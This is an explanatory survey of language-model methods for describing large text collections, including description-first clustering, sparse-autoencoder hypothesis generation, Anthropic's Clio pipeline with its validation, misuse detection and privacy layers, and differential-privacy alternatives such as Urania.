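Often a researcher has only one large set of texts and wants to know what kinds of text it contains. The usual approach is to embed the texts as vectors, group nearby vectors and then name the groups. BERTopic, a widely used topic model, works this way, and a language model can supply the names. But the clustering algorithm forms groups by distance alone, so there may be no phrase that fits every text in a group and excludes other texts.

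Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, reverse the order, so that the descriptions determine the clusters:

1. A language model reads a sample of the texts and a goal, such as "cluster by sentiment", and writes about 30 candidate descriptions.
2. A second model judges whether each description is true of each text.
3. An optimiser selects the required number of descriptions so that, as nearly as possible, each text fits exactly one.

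In the last step, a text that fits none of the selected descriptions adds a penalty of 1, and each description that a text fits beyond the first adds λ, often 0.5. Suppose λ is 0.5 and one selection leaves 10 texts uncovered and covers 12 texts twice, while another leaves 4 uncovered and covers 30 twice. The first has a total penalty of 10 + 6 = 16 and the second 4 + 15 = 19, so the optimiser selects the first.

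The researchers tested the method on texts with known categories. The table shows each method's average F1 score, in percent, for recovering those categories. LDA is a classical topic model based on word counts. Instructor is an embedding model that accepts instructions, so the researchers could give it the goal as well.

| Goal and texts | LDA | Instructor | Descriptions first |
|---|---|---|---|
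| Topic, AG News | 53 | 84 | 87 |
| Topic, DBpedia | 51 | 82 | 71 |
| Location, *New York Times* | 40 | 54 | 76 |
| Language, artificial texts | 83 | 25 | 97 |
| Writing style, artificial texts | 25 | 25 | 31 |

For topics, the embedding and description methods did about equally well. On DBpedia, the description method lost points mainly by merging animals and plants into "biology", which a user might not mind. For other goals, the embeddings failed badly. Random assignment would score 27% on the last two rows, so Instructor evidently kept grouping by topic regardless of the instruction. Style was hard for every method, although using GPT-4 as the proposer and a stronger second model raised the score from 31% to 45%.

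TopicGPT and LLooM, two systems from 2024, also use a language model to write topic descriptions, whereas BERTopic only names finished clusters. The drawback of writing descriptions first is that the second model must check every text against every candidate, which takes 30 million judgements for 30 candidates and a million texts. Clustering first requires only one embedding per text, which takes little compute, and one naming prompt per cluster. This is a good reason for Clio, which handles millions of conversations, to cluster before it describes.

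### Sentences as the parameters of a model

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use descriptions as parameters in ordinary statistical models:

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp( Σ_k w_k φ_k(x) )

Here φ_k(x) is 1 if the k-th sentence is true of text x and 0 otherwise, and w_k is its weight. With a weight of −5 for "is in English" and 3 for "is sports-related", a French text about football has a relative probability of e³, or about 20, and an English text about cooking has a relative probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A model with separate weights for each cluster sorts texts into groups, and a model whose weights change over time describes trends.

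The sentences are hard to fit because a gradient can't adjust words. The researchers temporarily replace each sentence with a direction in embedding space, which they can adjust. They then sort the texts by how far each one lies along that direction and ask a language model what kind of text comes late in the list. They keep the five suggested sentences whose truth correlates best with the direction. In each of ten further rounds, they remove the least useful sentence from the model they are fitting and search for a replacement. This is close to how Bills and colleagues searched for explainable directions in GPT-2, but with whole texts instead of tokens.

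On five collections with known topics, the method had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the earlier method of Wang and colleagues and 0.27 for simply prompting a model for topics. Without repeatedly replacing sentences, the method scored 0.53.

The same framework can find where one chatbot is better than another. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The fitted sentences showed that users tended to prefer Llama's answers to open-ended questions and Claude's answers to questions that were technical or contained code. The site's maintainers reached the same conclusion by hand.

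Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow, because a language model has to check every candidate sentence against every text, and that some of the sentences it produces are redundant.

### Autoencoder features as ready-made groups

Sparse autoencoders avoid most of these judgements. Each feature divides a collection into the texts that activate it and those that don't, and one pass through the autoencoder gives this division for every feature. A language model then only needs to describe the few features that matter.

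*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for finding features of texts that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. It embeds each text as a whole and trains a small sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, so a feature has one activation per text instead of one per token. A lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, then selects the 20 features that best predict the outcome. For each of these, GPT-4o writes three explanations based on texts where the feature's activation is high and texts where it is low. The method keeps the explanation that best predicts the activations on 200 other texts.

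The measure of a hypothesis is its separation score:

S = | E[Y | h true] − E[Y | h false] |

Here Y is the outcome, and E is its average. If Y is 1 for the reviews in set A and 0 for those in set B, the legroom statement has S = 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6, the same as V, but the two scores differ when the sets are unequal in size. If set B had 500 reviews and the statement were still true of 20% of them, V would stay at 0.6. But only 40 of the 140 reviews that mention legroom would then come from set A, along with 10 of the 410 that don't, so S would fall to 0.26.

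The regression selects features, but users read explanations, so it matters how much predictive power survives the translation into words. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

S(explanation) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(feature inactive), P(explanation false))

Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.30, and both the feature and its explanation apply to 5% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the explanation's score must be at least 0.195. Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50 for GPT-4's neuron explanations. At those values, δ would be above 0.5, and the explanation would not be guaranteed a positive score.

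#### How many hypotheses hold up

Movva and colleagues tested the explanations on new texts from three collections: pairs of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The costs and times are for the speeches.

| Method | Hypotheses confirmed, out of 60 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
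| Sentences as parameters | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic, with topics named by a model | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC, which prompts a model with labelled examples | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

A quarter of the HypotheSAEs proposals failed, as did at least 60% of those from the other methods. The test was strict, in part because hypotheses were tested in sets of 20 and each needed a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. All 20 also went into one regression, so a true hypothesis could fail because it repeated another. GPT-4o mini labeled which texts each hypothesis was true of, so some of the 45 HypotheSAEs proposals that passed may depend on that model's labeling.

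Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but it used hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which practically restates the rating.

Some confirmed hypotheses are also less interesting than they look. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled Congress and presumably handled more of its routine procedure, so the phrase may reflect which party was in charge more than what it believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this problem by letting researchers name other variables for the selection step to account for. This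 only requires changing the regression, because the features exist before selection begins.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Known concepts can usually be handled well by other methods, such as prompting, but few methods can list concepts that nobody thought to look for. Doubts about whether features are part of a model's computation also matter less here, because an unused feature can still pick out a useful group of texts, and researchers can test its description on new data.

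### Comparing datasets and models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to data from any model. They pass each text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 features, and record each feature's highest activation in the text. To compare two datasets, they compute the difference score for features instead of statements, subtracting the share of texts that activate a feature in one dataset from the share in the other.

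The feature labels are sometimes wrong, so the researchers relabel the 200 features with the largest differences. A language model then condenses the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and another model checks each hypothesis on every text. The researchers compared Grok 4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok was 20 percentage points more likely to clarify ambiguities. For example, one riddle described eggs in a carton but ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before.

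Jiang and colleagues also built two comparison methods in which a language model reads pairs of responses and lists the differences. These methods cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder method, and when the judge checked their hypotheses, the differences were smaller on average. In comparisons among many models, more of the autoencoder's hypotheses also passed the check.

But the advantage may depend on the comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the same autoencoder approach with a pipeline in which a language model notes the differences between two responses to each prompt, an algorithm clusters the notes, and a model summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. As the title indicates, the simpler pipeline is competitive. Autoencoders still have a clear advantage in reuse, since a new comparison doesn't require a model to reread all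 the old responses.

#### Concepts that occur together

Features can also reveal unexpected links within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure how often two features occur in the same text with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / ( −log p(i, j) )

The normalized pointwise mutual information of two features is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, and half of the texts with one also contain the other, the value is 0.74. The researchers look for pairs with high values but dissimilar labels, which excludes obvious links such as "dog" and "pet". In a test, they hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, but a language model that read the whole collection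 found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

In 10,000 training examples for the open model Tulu 3, prompts with maths, lists and mathematical notation tended to have answers that activated a feature for "hope". These answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this link. Tests with new prompts confirmed that Tulu had learned to use the phrase, mainly in response to multi-part problems about a character in a story. Some coding problems of that form also triggered it.

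Choosing which features to use also allows texts to be clustered by something other than topic. Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by topic, such as money or counting. Using only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how they were explained, such as solutions that proceed with "First" and "Then". Using only the groups' descriptions, a model assigned 55–75% of solutions to the right group, compared with 42–98% for the ordinary clusters, so the boundaries between the new groups are not especially sharp.

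#### Holding out prompts and finding errors

When comparing models, two answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If a prompt about lentil soup has answers in both the data used to propose differences and the data used to test them, a statement about lentils may pass the test for that reason alone. To avoid this, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits the data by prompt. A language model reads pairs of answers, usually 20, with one answer from each model in every pair, and proposes a difference. A blinded test on answers to other prompts then shows whether the statement helps to tell the two models apart.

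Other tools look for groups of texts on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds words in particular contexts that one language model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) ranks features by how often a classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five PhD students found the ranking helpful in a trial, but for some features with high error rates, the excerpts were too short to show whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

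All of these methods measure one statement or feature at a time. Measuring how different two sets are overall is harder, and *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that people who compare model outputs have no shared unit for it. One participant asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on what the reader wants to know, so someone has to decide that before a system can measure the difference.

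## How Clio summarises conversations that nobody reads

Researchers who compare groups of texts can usually read some of them, at least to check a description. Anthropic's staff mostly shouldn't read users' conversations with Claude, because people discuss medical problems and business plans in them. *Clio*, by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, therefore presents a system in which Claude reads the conversations and most analysts see only its descriptions of groups of conversations.

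An invented conversation can illustrate each stage. A user pastes in a cover letter for a nursing job at a named hospital in Leeds and asks Claude to make it shorter and less stiff. In a second message, the user asks how to explain a two-year gap in employment.

### From a conversation to a named cluster

A Clio run starts with a random sample. The researchers sometimes sampled whole conversations, so that each had the same chance of inclusion. In other runs they sampled Claude's replies and kept only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, along with everything before it. This makes longer conversations more likely to be included. If the sample is a small fraction of all replies, a conversation with 20 replies is about ten times as likely to be included as one with two. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, can also narrow the sample by answering a yes-or-no question about each conversation,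 such as whether it relates to US politics.

The next step extracts facets. A program can count the turns in a conversation, but Haiku extracts the other facets by answering questions about the conversation. One question is what the user's overall request was, which Haiku is instructed to answer in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. For the nurse, the answer might be "to shorten a cover letter for a nursing job and explain a gap in employment", which leaves out the hospital and the city. Other facets would record that the conversation was in English and that it scored 1 on a five-point scale for concern.

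Clio clusters conversations using only one of these short answers, so the question it answers determines which conversations are grouped together. If the question were about the user's prompting style, the nurse's conversation might be grouped with others in which someone pastes in a draft and asks for changes, whatever the draft is about.

An embedding model turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and the k-means algorithm divides the vectors into k clusters. It tries to minimise

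Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_c(i)‖²

where x_i is the vector for summary i, c(i) is its cluster, and μ_c(i) is the average of all the vectors in that cluster. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The researchers choose k in advance, and it can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps its values secret because they would help people who misuse Claude in a coordinated way to stay below the volume at which they would form a cluster of their own.

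A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The name and description should fit most of the summaries in the cluster and distinguish them from those outside it. For the nurse's cluster, the outside summaries might be requests to improve a CV or write a thank-you note after an interview. "Help with job applications" would then be too broad, and "write and revise cover letters" would be better.

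The outsiders serve as hard negatives, but only for writing the name. No scorer then tests the name on them.

### A hierarchy and a map

A run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also organises them into broader categories. The number of categories shrinks by the same ratio at each level:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the target number of categories at level l, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is (1/100)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

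The names may not all fit into one prompt, so the system first uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods and assigns each cluster to the best category. It then renames each category based on the clusters assigned to it. The nurse's cluster might go into "help with job applications and career planning", and that category into "draft and edit professional documents".

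Cluster names near the top of the hierarchy can become very broad. *Clio* gives examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One user asked about concepts that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, and another wanted to use less graphics memory when fine-tuning a language model. These requests were in separate, sensible base clusters, but both were in the top-level cluster "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That name is accurate but gives readers almost no idea of what either user asked.

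Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a map on which similar clusters are close together. They can also colour the map by another facet, for example to see which clusters have the most conversations in Spanish.

The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Reading the conversations with Haiku costs $45, naming the clusters costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs 6 cents. At this rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500.

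### Checks by hand and with known topics

The researchers checked each stage by hand, using both random conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The table shows how often they judged the output accurate.

| Output | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Name of a base cluster | 99% | 96% |
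| Name of a higher-level category | 95% | 99% |

The first row is based on 200 conversations, and each of the others on about 183 clusters or categories. Most of the bad summaries were of long conversations on several topics, where Claude had left out some of the requests. If Claude left out the nurse's question about the employment gap, no later stage could recover it.

The researchers also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. They did not measure recall, so it is unclear how many requests about cover letters, for example, ended up in other clusters. They acknowledge that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of one cluster can understate how common that behaviour is.

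To test the stages together, the researchers created conversations with known topics. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and theological questions. Claude divided these into narrower topics, wrote opening messages that varied in length, tone and language, and continued each conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly across 15 languages.

Clio summarised and clustered them as usual. Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 original categories, and a conversation counted as correct if its cluster went to the category it came from:

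accuracy = (1/N) Σ_c n(c, g(c))

Here N is the number of conversations, g(c) is the category Claude chose for cluster c, and n(c, g(c)) is the number of conversations in the cluster that came from that category. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for guessing.

It was highest in English, at 95.4%, and lowest in Georgian, at 92.7%. The other languages ranged from 93.5% for Turkish to 95.2% for Ukrainian. With about 1,300 conversations per language, each figure has a standard error of around 0.7 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, though the gap between English and Georgian probably isn't.

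Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 kinds of harmful or unethical request. The researchers suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects made both the summaries and the test conversations worse. Some categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, also overlapped.

The test that produced the 94% was fairly easy, because Claude received the correct list of categories and only had to match clusters to it. The conversations were also easier to categorise than real ones, since Claude had written each to fit a topic. When Clio had to create its own top-level categories, the researchers judged the results by eye. Most software questions went into one sensible category, but many questions about geopolitics went into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

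### Whether another run would find the same clusters

None of these checks shows whether Clio would find the same categories with a different number of clusters, random starting point or prompt. It may not, because the conversations, as the researchers describe them, form a continuum rather than well-separated groups, so k-means often has to draw a boundary where there is no gap. With more clusters, the nurse's conversation might join one about applications for healthcare jobs. Even if the number of clusters stayed the same, different starting centres could move the boundary between cover letters and CVs, which would change the size of both clusters.

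The accuracy score can't settle this, because smaller clusters tend to mix fewer categories, which makes a high score easier to reach. If every conversation had its own cluster, the score would only measure how well Claude classifies individual summaries.

A direct test would be to run the pipeline twice on the same conversations and look at every pair of them. If A is the share of pairs that both runs put together or both keep apart, the adjusted Rand index is

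ARI = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance)

where A_chance is the agreement expected from random clusters of the same sizes. The index is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Clio* reports no such comparison.

The closest evidence comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use Claude for job tasks. The researchers measured the share of use for each task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, first by having Claude match individual conversations to tasks and then by having it match whole Clio clusters. They repeated the second method with clusters of several sizes. The table shows the lowest correlations between the two sets of shares.

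| Level of detail | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Individual tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The comparison is an imperfect test of stability because the two samples came from different, though overlapping, periods, and only the clustered one included conversations unrelated to work. O*NET also contains near-duplicate tasks, so two reasonable assignments can disagree. But the pattern is what one would expect if the boundaries between small clusters are partly arbitrary. It seems reasonable to trust the shares of broad categories but be wary of any ranking of narrow ones.

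When Claude proposes higher-level categories, it is prompted to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This is useful for monitoring, but could make harmful uses look more prominent than they are.

Clio can easily miss rare behaviour. K-means has no category for outliers, so an unusual conversation goes into the nearest cluster, whose name has to fit most of its members. If 1% of a cluster's conversations are about something else, the chance that the 50 sampled summaries include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and one summary in 50 would hardly affect the name. To protect privacy, ordinary runs also discard clusters with too few conversations or users. The researchers accept that Clio would probably miss a single case of extreme misuse, and that finding no cluster for a behaviour does not prove it is absent.

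Outsiders can't rerun Clio on Claude's conversations, but they can run similar software on public ones. *Kura*, by jxnl, is an open-source library that reproduces the main stages, from summaries to a hierarchy. In *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer*, Phylliida (2025) released another version and applied it to about 400,000 WildChat conversations with Qwen 3 8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. *Urania* (2025) rebuilds the pipeline with formal privacy guarantees. Testing several seeds and values of k with the open versions would be fairly easy, since only the stages after summarisation need repeating.

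### What people used Claude for

The main run in *Clio* covered a million random conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude during one week in October 2024. The largest top-level category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10%. Education made up more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%.

The small clusters included dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and running Dungeons & Dragons games. Another, which a researcher listing categories in advance would be unlikely to think of, was about counting the r's in "strawberry", a popular way to catch out chatbots.

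Another run, on 2.3 million conversations, compared languages. For each cluster, the researchers divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample. For example, if 2% of all conversations were in Japanese but 6% of those about elderly care were, the ratio would be 3. The researchers found that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than usual to be about ageing populations and elderly care. This run sampled replies, so long conversations were overrepresented.

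These results may not apply to other chatbots. When the researchers ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, they found many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, an unusually large share of conversations tested the limits of the models. Both collections came from free websites for trying out models, which probably attracted different users from those of a commercial assistant.

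### Coordinated misuse and classifier errors

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. These runs omit the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

Clusters can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic then banned the accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some patterns that a search for matching text would have missed.

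Clio can also help when staff don't know what to look for. Anthropic ran it after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. Staff review suspicious clusters before acting, and Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's output.

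The third use is to find mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. For 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared each cluster's average concern score, as rated by Claude, with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters where the two disagreed were of interest because they pointed to possible classifier mistakes.

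Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores, which suggests false positives. These clusters included requests for advice on CVs and job applications, probably because such requests contain a lot of personal information, and the nurse's cover letter could easily have been flagged too. The classifiers also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

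Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

The researchers treated Claude's concern scores as the correct answers for this comparison. In the manual check, those scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, so some of the disagreements must be Claude's mistakes. Averaging over a cluster reduces random errors, but it wouldn't help if Claude were consistently too lenient about one kind of request.

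### Fixed categories

Change is hard to track with discovered clusters. A later run may divide the same requests differently, so a category can appear to grow just because its boundary has moved. Fixed categories avoid this and allow comparisons with other data, such as employment statistics.

Handa and colleagues therefore adapted Clio to sort conversations into O*NET tasks. O*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for one prompt, so they used Clio's method to arrange them in a hierarchy, with 12 broad tasks at the top level and 474 narrower ones at the middle level. Claude first judged whether a conversation might involve an occupational task, then chose a branch at each level. In a manual check of 150 conversations, the choice was acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the bottom, so roughly one choice in twenty went wrong at each step.

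Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, whereas the Clio paper had put coding at 15–25% across Claude and the two public collections. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first, which uses O*NET occupations, leaves out conversations with no link to an occupation and includes work such as data analysis and fixing networks.

The labels also describe tasks, not users. Handa and colleagues point out that many questions about nutrition probably come from people planning their own meals, not from dietitians. The nurse's request might be labelled as a careers adviser's work.

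They also report that about 36% of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. A task counted if it appeared in at least 15 of the million sampled conversations (0.0015%), from at least five accounts. More tasks would pass this threshold in a larger sample, so the 36% partly reflects sample size.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, which covered 1.5 million conversations, used categories fixed in advance. GPT-5 assigned individual messages to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of messages. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, far less than in the studies of Claude. Many programmers may prefer other tools, but the studies also used different units, as OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations.

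Even people find such categories hard to apply consistently. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, draws attention to the agreement between the people who labelled 149 WildChat conversations to check the classifiers. For topics, their agreement was only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two people chose the same topic about 60% of the time. Clio's synthetic test avoided this disagreement because every conversation had a known topic. Real conversations don't come with known topics, which is another reason not to expect 94% accuracy on them.

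OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series, with data from July 2024 to September 2026. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for download under an open licence. OpenAI warns that the figures exclude business accounts and its coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate technical and business use.

Other researchers have adopted similar methods. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies Australian conversations from WildChat, following earlier large-scale analyses, so some of its results can be compared with theirs. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, a model first describes the user from their conversations, including their field of study if they are a student. It then uses that description to classify each conversation. This should help with short or ambiguous requests,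 but a wrong guess about the user could affect the labels on all of their conversations.

### Both methods on the same conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied fixed categories and clustering to the same data. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, totalling 202,590 conversations. One model assigned each conversation to one of OpenAI's 24 topics. They also clustered each country's conversations separately, embedding them, dividing them into 500 small clusters and merging these into between 36 and 53 topics. One model drafted the names, a model from another company judged them, and the researchers reviewed the results. In Clio's pipeline, by contrast, Claude models write the summaries and names and build the hierarchy.

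The results for the fixed categories looked much like OpenAI's global figures. Practical guidance came first at 28.8%, followed by seeking information at 22.0% and writing at 21.5%. The clusters showed more differences between countries. The largest cluster in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%. Current affairs made up 7.0% of conversations in Nigeria, and ways to earn money online made up nearly 6% in India and Pakistan.

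Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the fixed categories hide these uses, but this is partly a result of looking only at the broad groups. OpenAI's 24 topics include translation and health, and with these labels Pakistan came first for translation and Brazil for health. Their argument is stronger for religious questions and online earning, which have no topic of their own. But the participants came from a website that pays for small online tasks, so their interest in earning money online is unsurprising.

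Clustering each country separately also makes some contrasts hard to interpret. Religion appeared as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Indian and Brazilian users may rarely ask about it, or their questions may have been too scattered to form their own cluster and were placed in clusters with other names. Having seen the theme in the clusters, researchers could apply a fixed label for religion to all four countries to find out which explanation is right.

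## What privacy such summaries give

The nurse's cover letter named a hospital in Leeds, and few applicants there will have had a two-year gap in employment, so anyone who saw both details might be able to identify the nurse. *Clio* defines private information broadly enough to cover this, including anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

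### Clio's four layers

To protect privacy, Clio first instructs Haiku to leave out identifying details. It then requires each cluster to contain a minimum number of both conversations and accounts, so one person with hundreds of conversations cannot form a cluster alone. Clio also instructs Claude 3.5 Sonnet to omit private details when it names and describes each cluster. Finally, a model audits the descriptions, and the system removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

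The auditor scores text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could single out an individual, 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 means it has no identifying details. Scores of 1 and 2 count as private.

The researchers used the same auditor to measure how much private information remained at each stage. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The researchers also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after adding fictional private details, such as names and addresses, to about half of them. It classified 98% correctly.

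These results are encouraging, but when a test finds no private descriptions among n clusters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. With 100 conversations per cluster, as in its cost estimate, that would be 50 or 250 clusters, so the failure rate could be as high as 6% or 1.2%. The test also can't detect kinds of private information that the auditor doesn't recognise.

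Several imperfect layers provide strong protection only if they fail on different conversations. Haiku's summaries reduced the private share from 10% to 1.5%, so roughly 15% of the private cases got through. Three layers that each missed 15% would together miss about 0.3% if their failures were independent, but 15% if they all missed the same cases. The researchers acknowledge that failures may be correlated, which seems likely when Claude models do all three jobs. A new model or prompt could also change the failure rate, so the tests are evidence about only one version of the system. They don't guarantee privacy, and the researchers say that formal guarantees are hard to apply to such rich descriptions.

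### Differential privacy

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy. It limits how much one record can affect what a system publishes. Suppose two datasets, x and x′, are identical except that one has an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε is small, any output is almost as likely without the record as with it, so the output reveals little about whether the record was in the data. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails, often around one in 100,000 or less.

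The simplest way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. Suppose a company publishes the number of people who asked about cover letters, and the true number is 120 with the nurse and 119 without. Each person changes the count by at most 1, so the company adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If c is the true count, the probability density of publishing y is

p(y) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|y − c|)

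Changing c from 119 to 120 changes |y − c| by at most 1, so it changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε. The definition therefore holds with δ = 0. With ε = 1, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the nurse was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the published number.

The noise has the same size whatever the true count. In 95% of cases it is smaller than about 3/ε, which gives these ranges:

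| True count | Published count, ε = 1 | Published count, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 117 to 123 | 90 to 150 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

With ε = 1, the count of 120 is still accurate to within 2.5%, but the count of 3 is nearly useless. This is intended, because a reliable count of 3 would reveal a lot about three people.

A minimum cluster size also hides small groups, but exact figures can sometimes reveal them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system suppresses the "high" category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. Adding noise to the published numbers would make this subtraction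 unreliable.

### Descriptions written from keywords

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence. *Urania*, from Google, avoids the problem by making the language model write its descriptions from noisy statistics:

1. The system summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
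3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes a name and description from those keywords alone.

One conversation can change five keyword counts, so the noise in step 4 has a scale of 5/ε instead of 1/ε. The fixed list can come from public conversations, or from the private ones through a differentially private method. The last step needs no further protection, because nothing a model does with differentially private statistics can weaken their guarantee. Unlike Clio, Urania would therefore keep its guarantee even if the model ignored every instruction about personal details.

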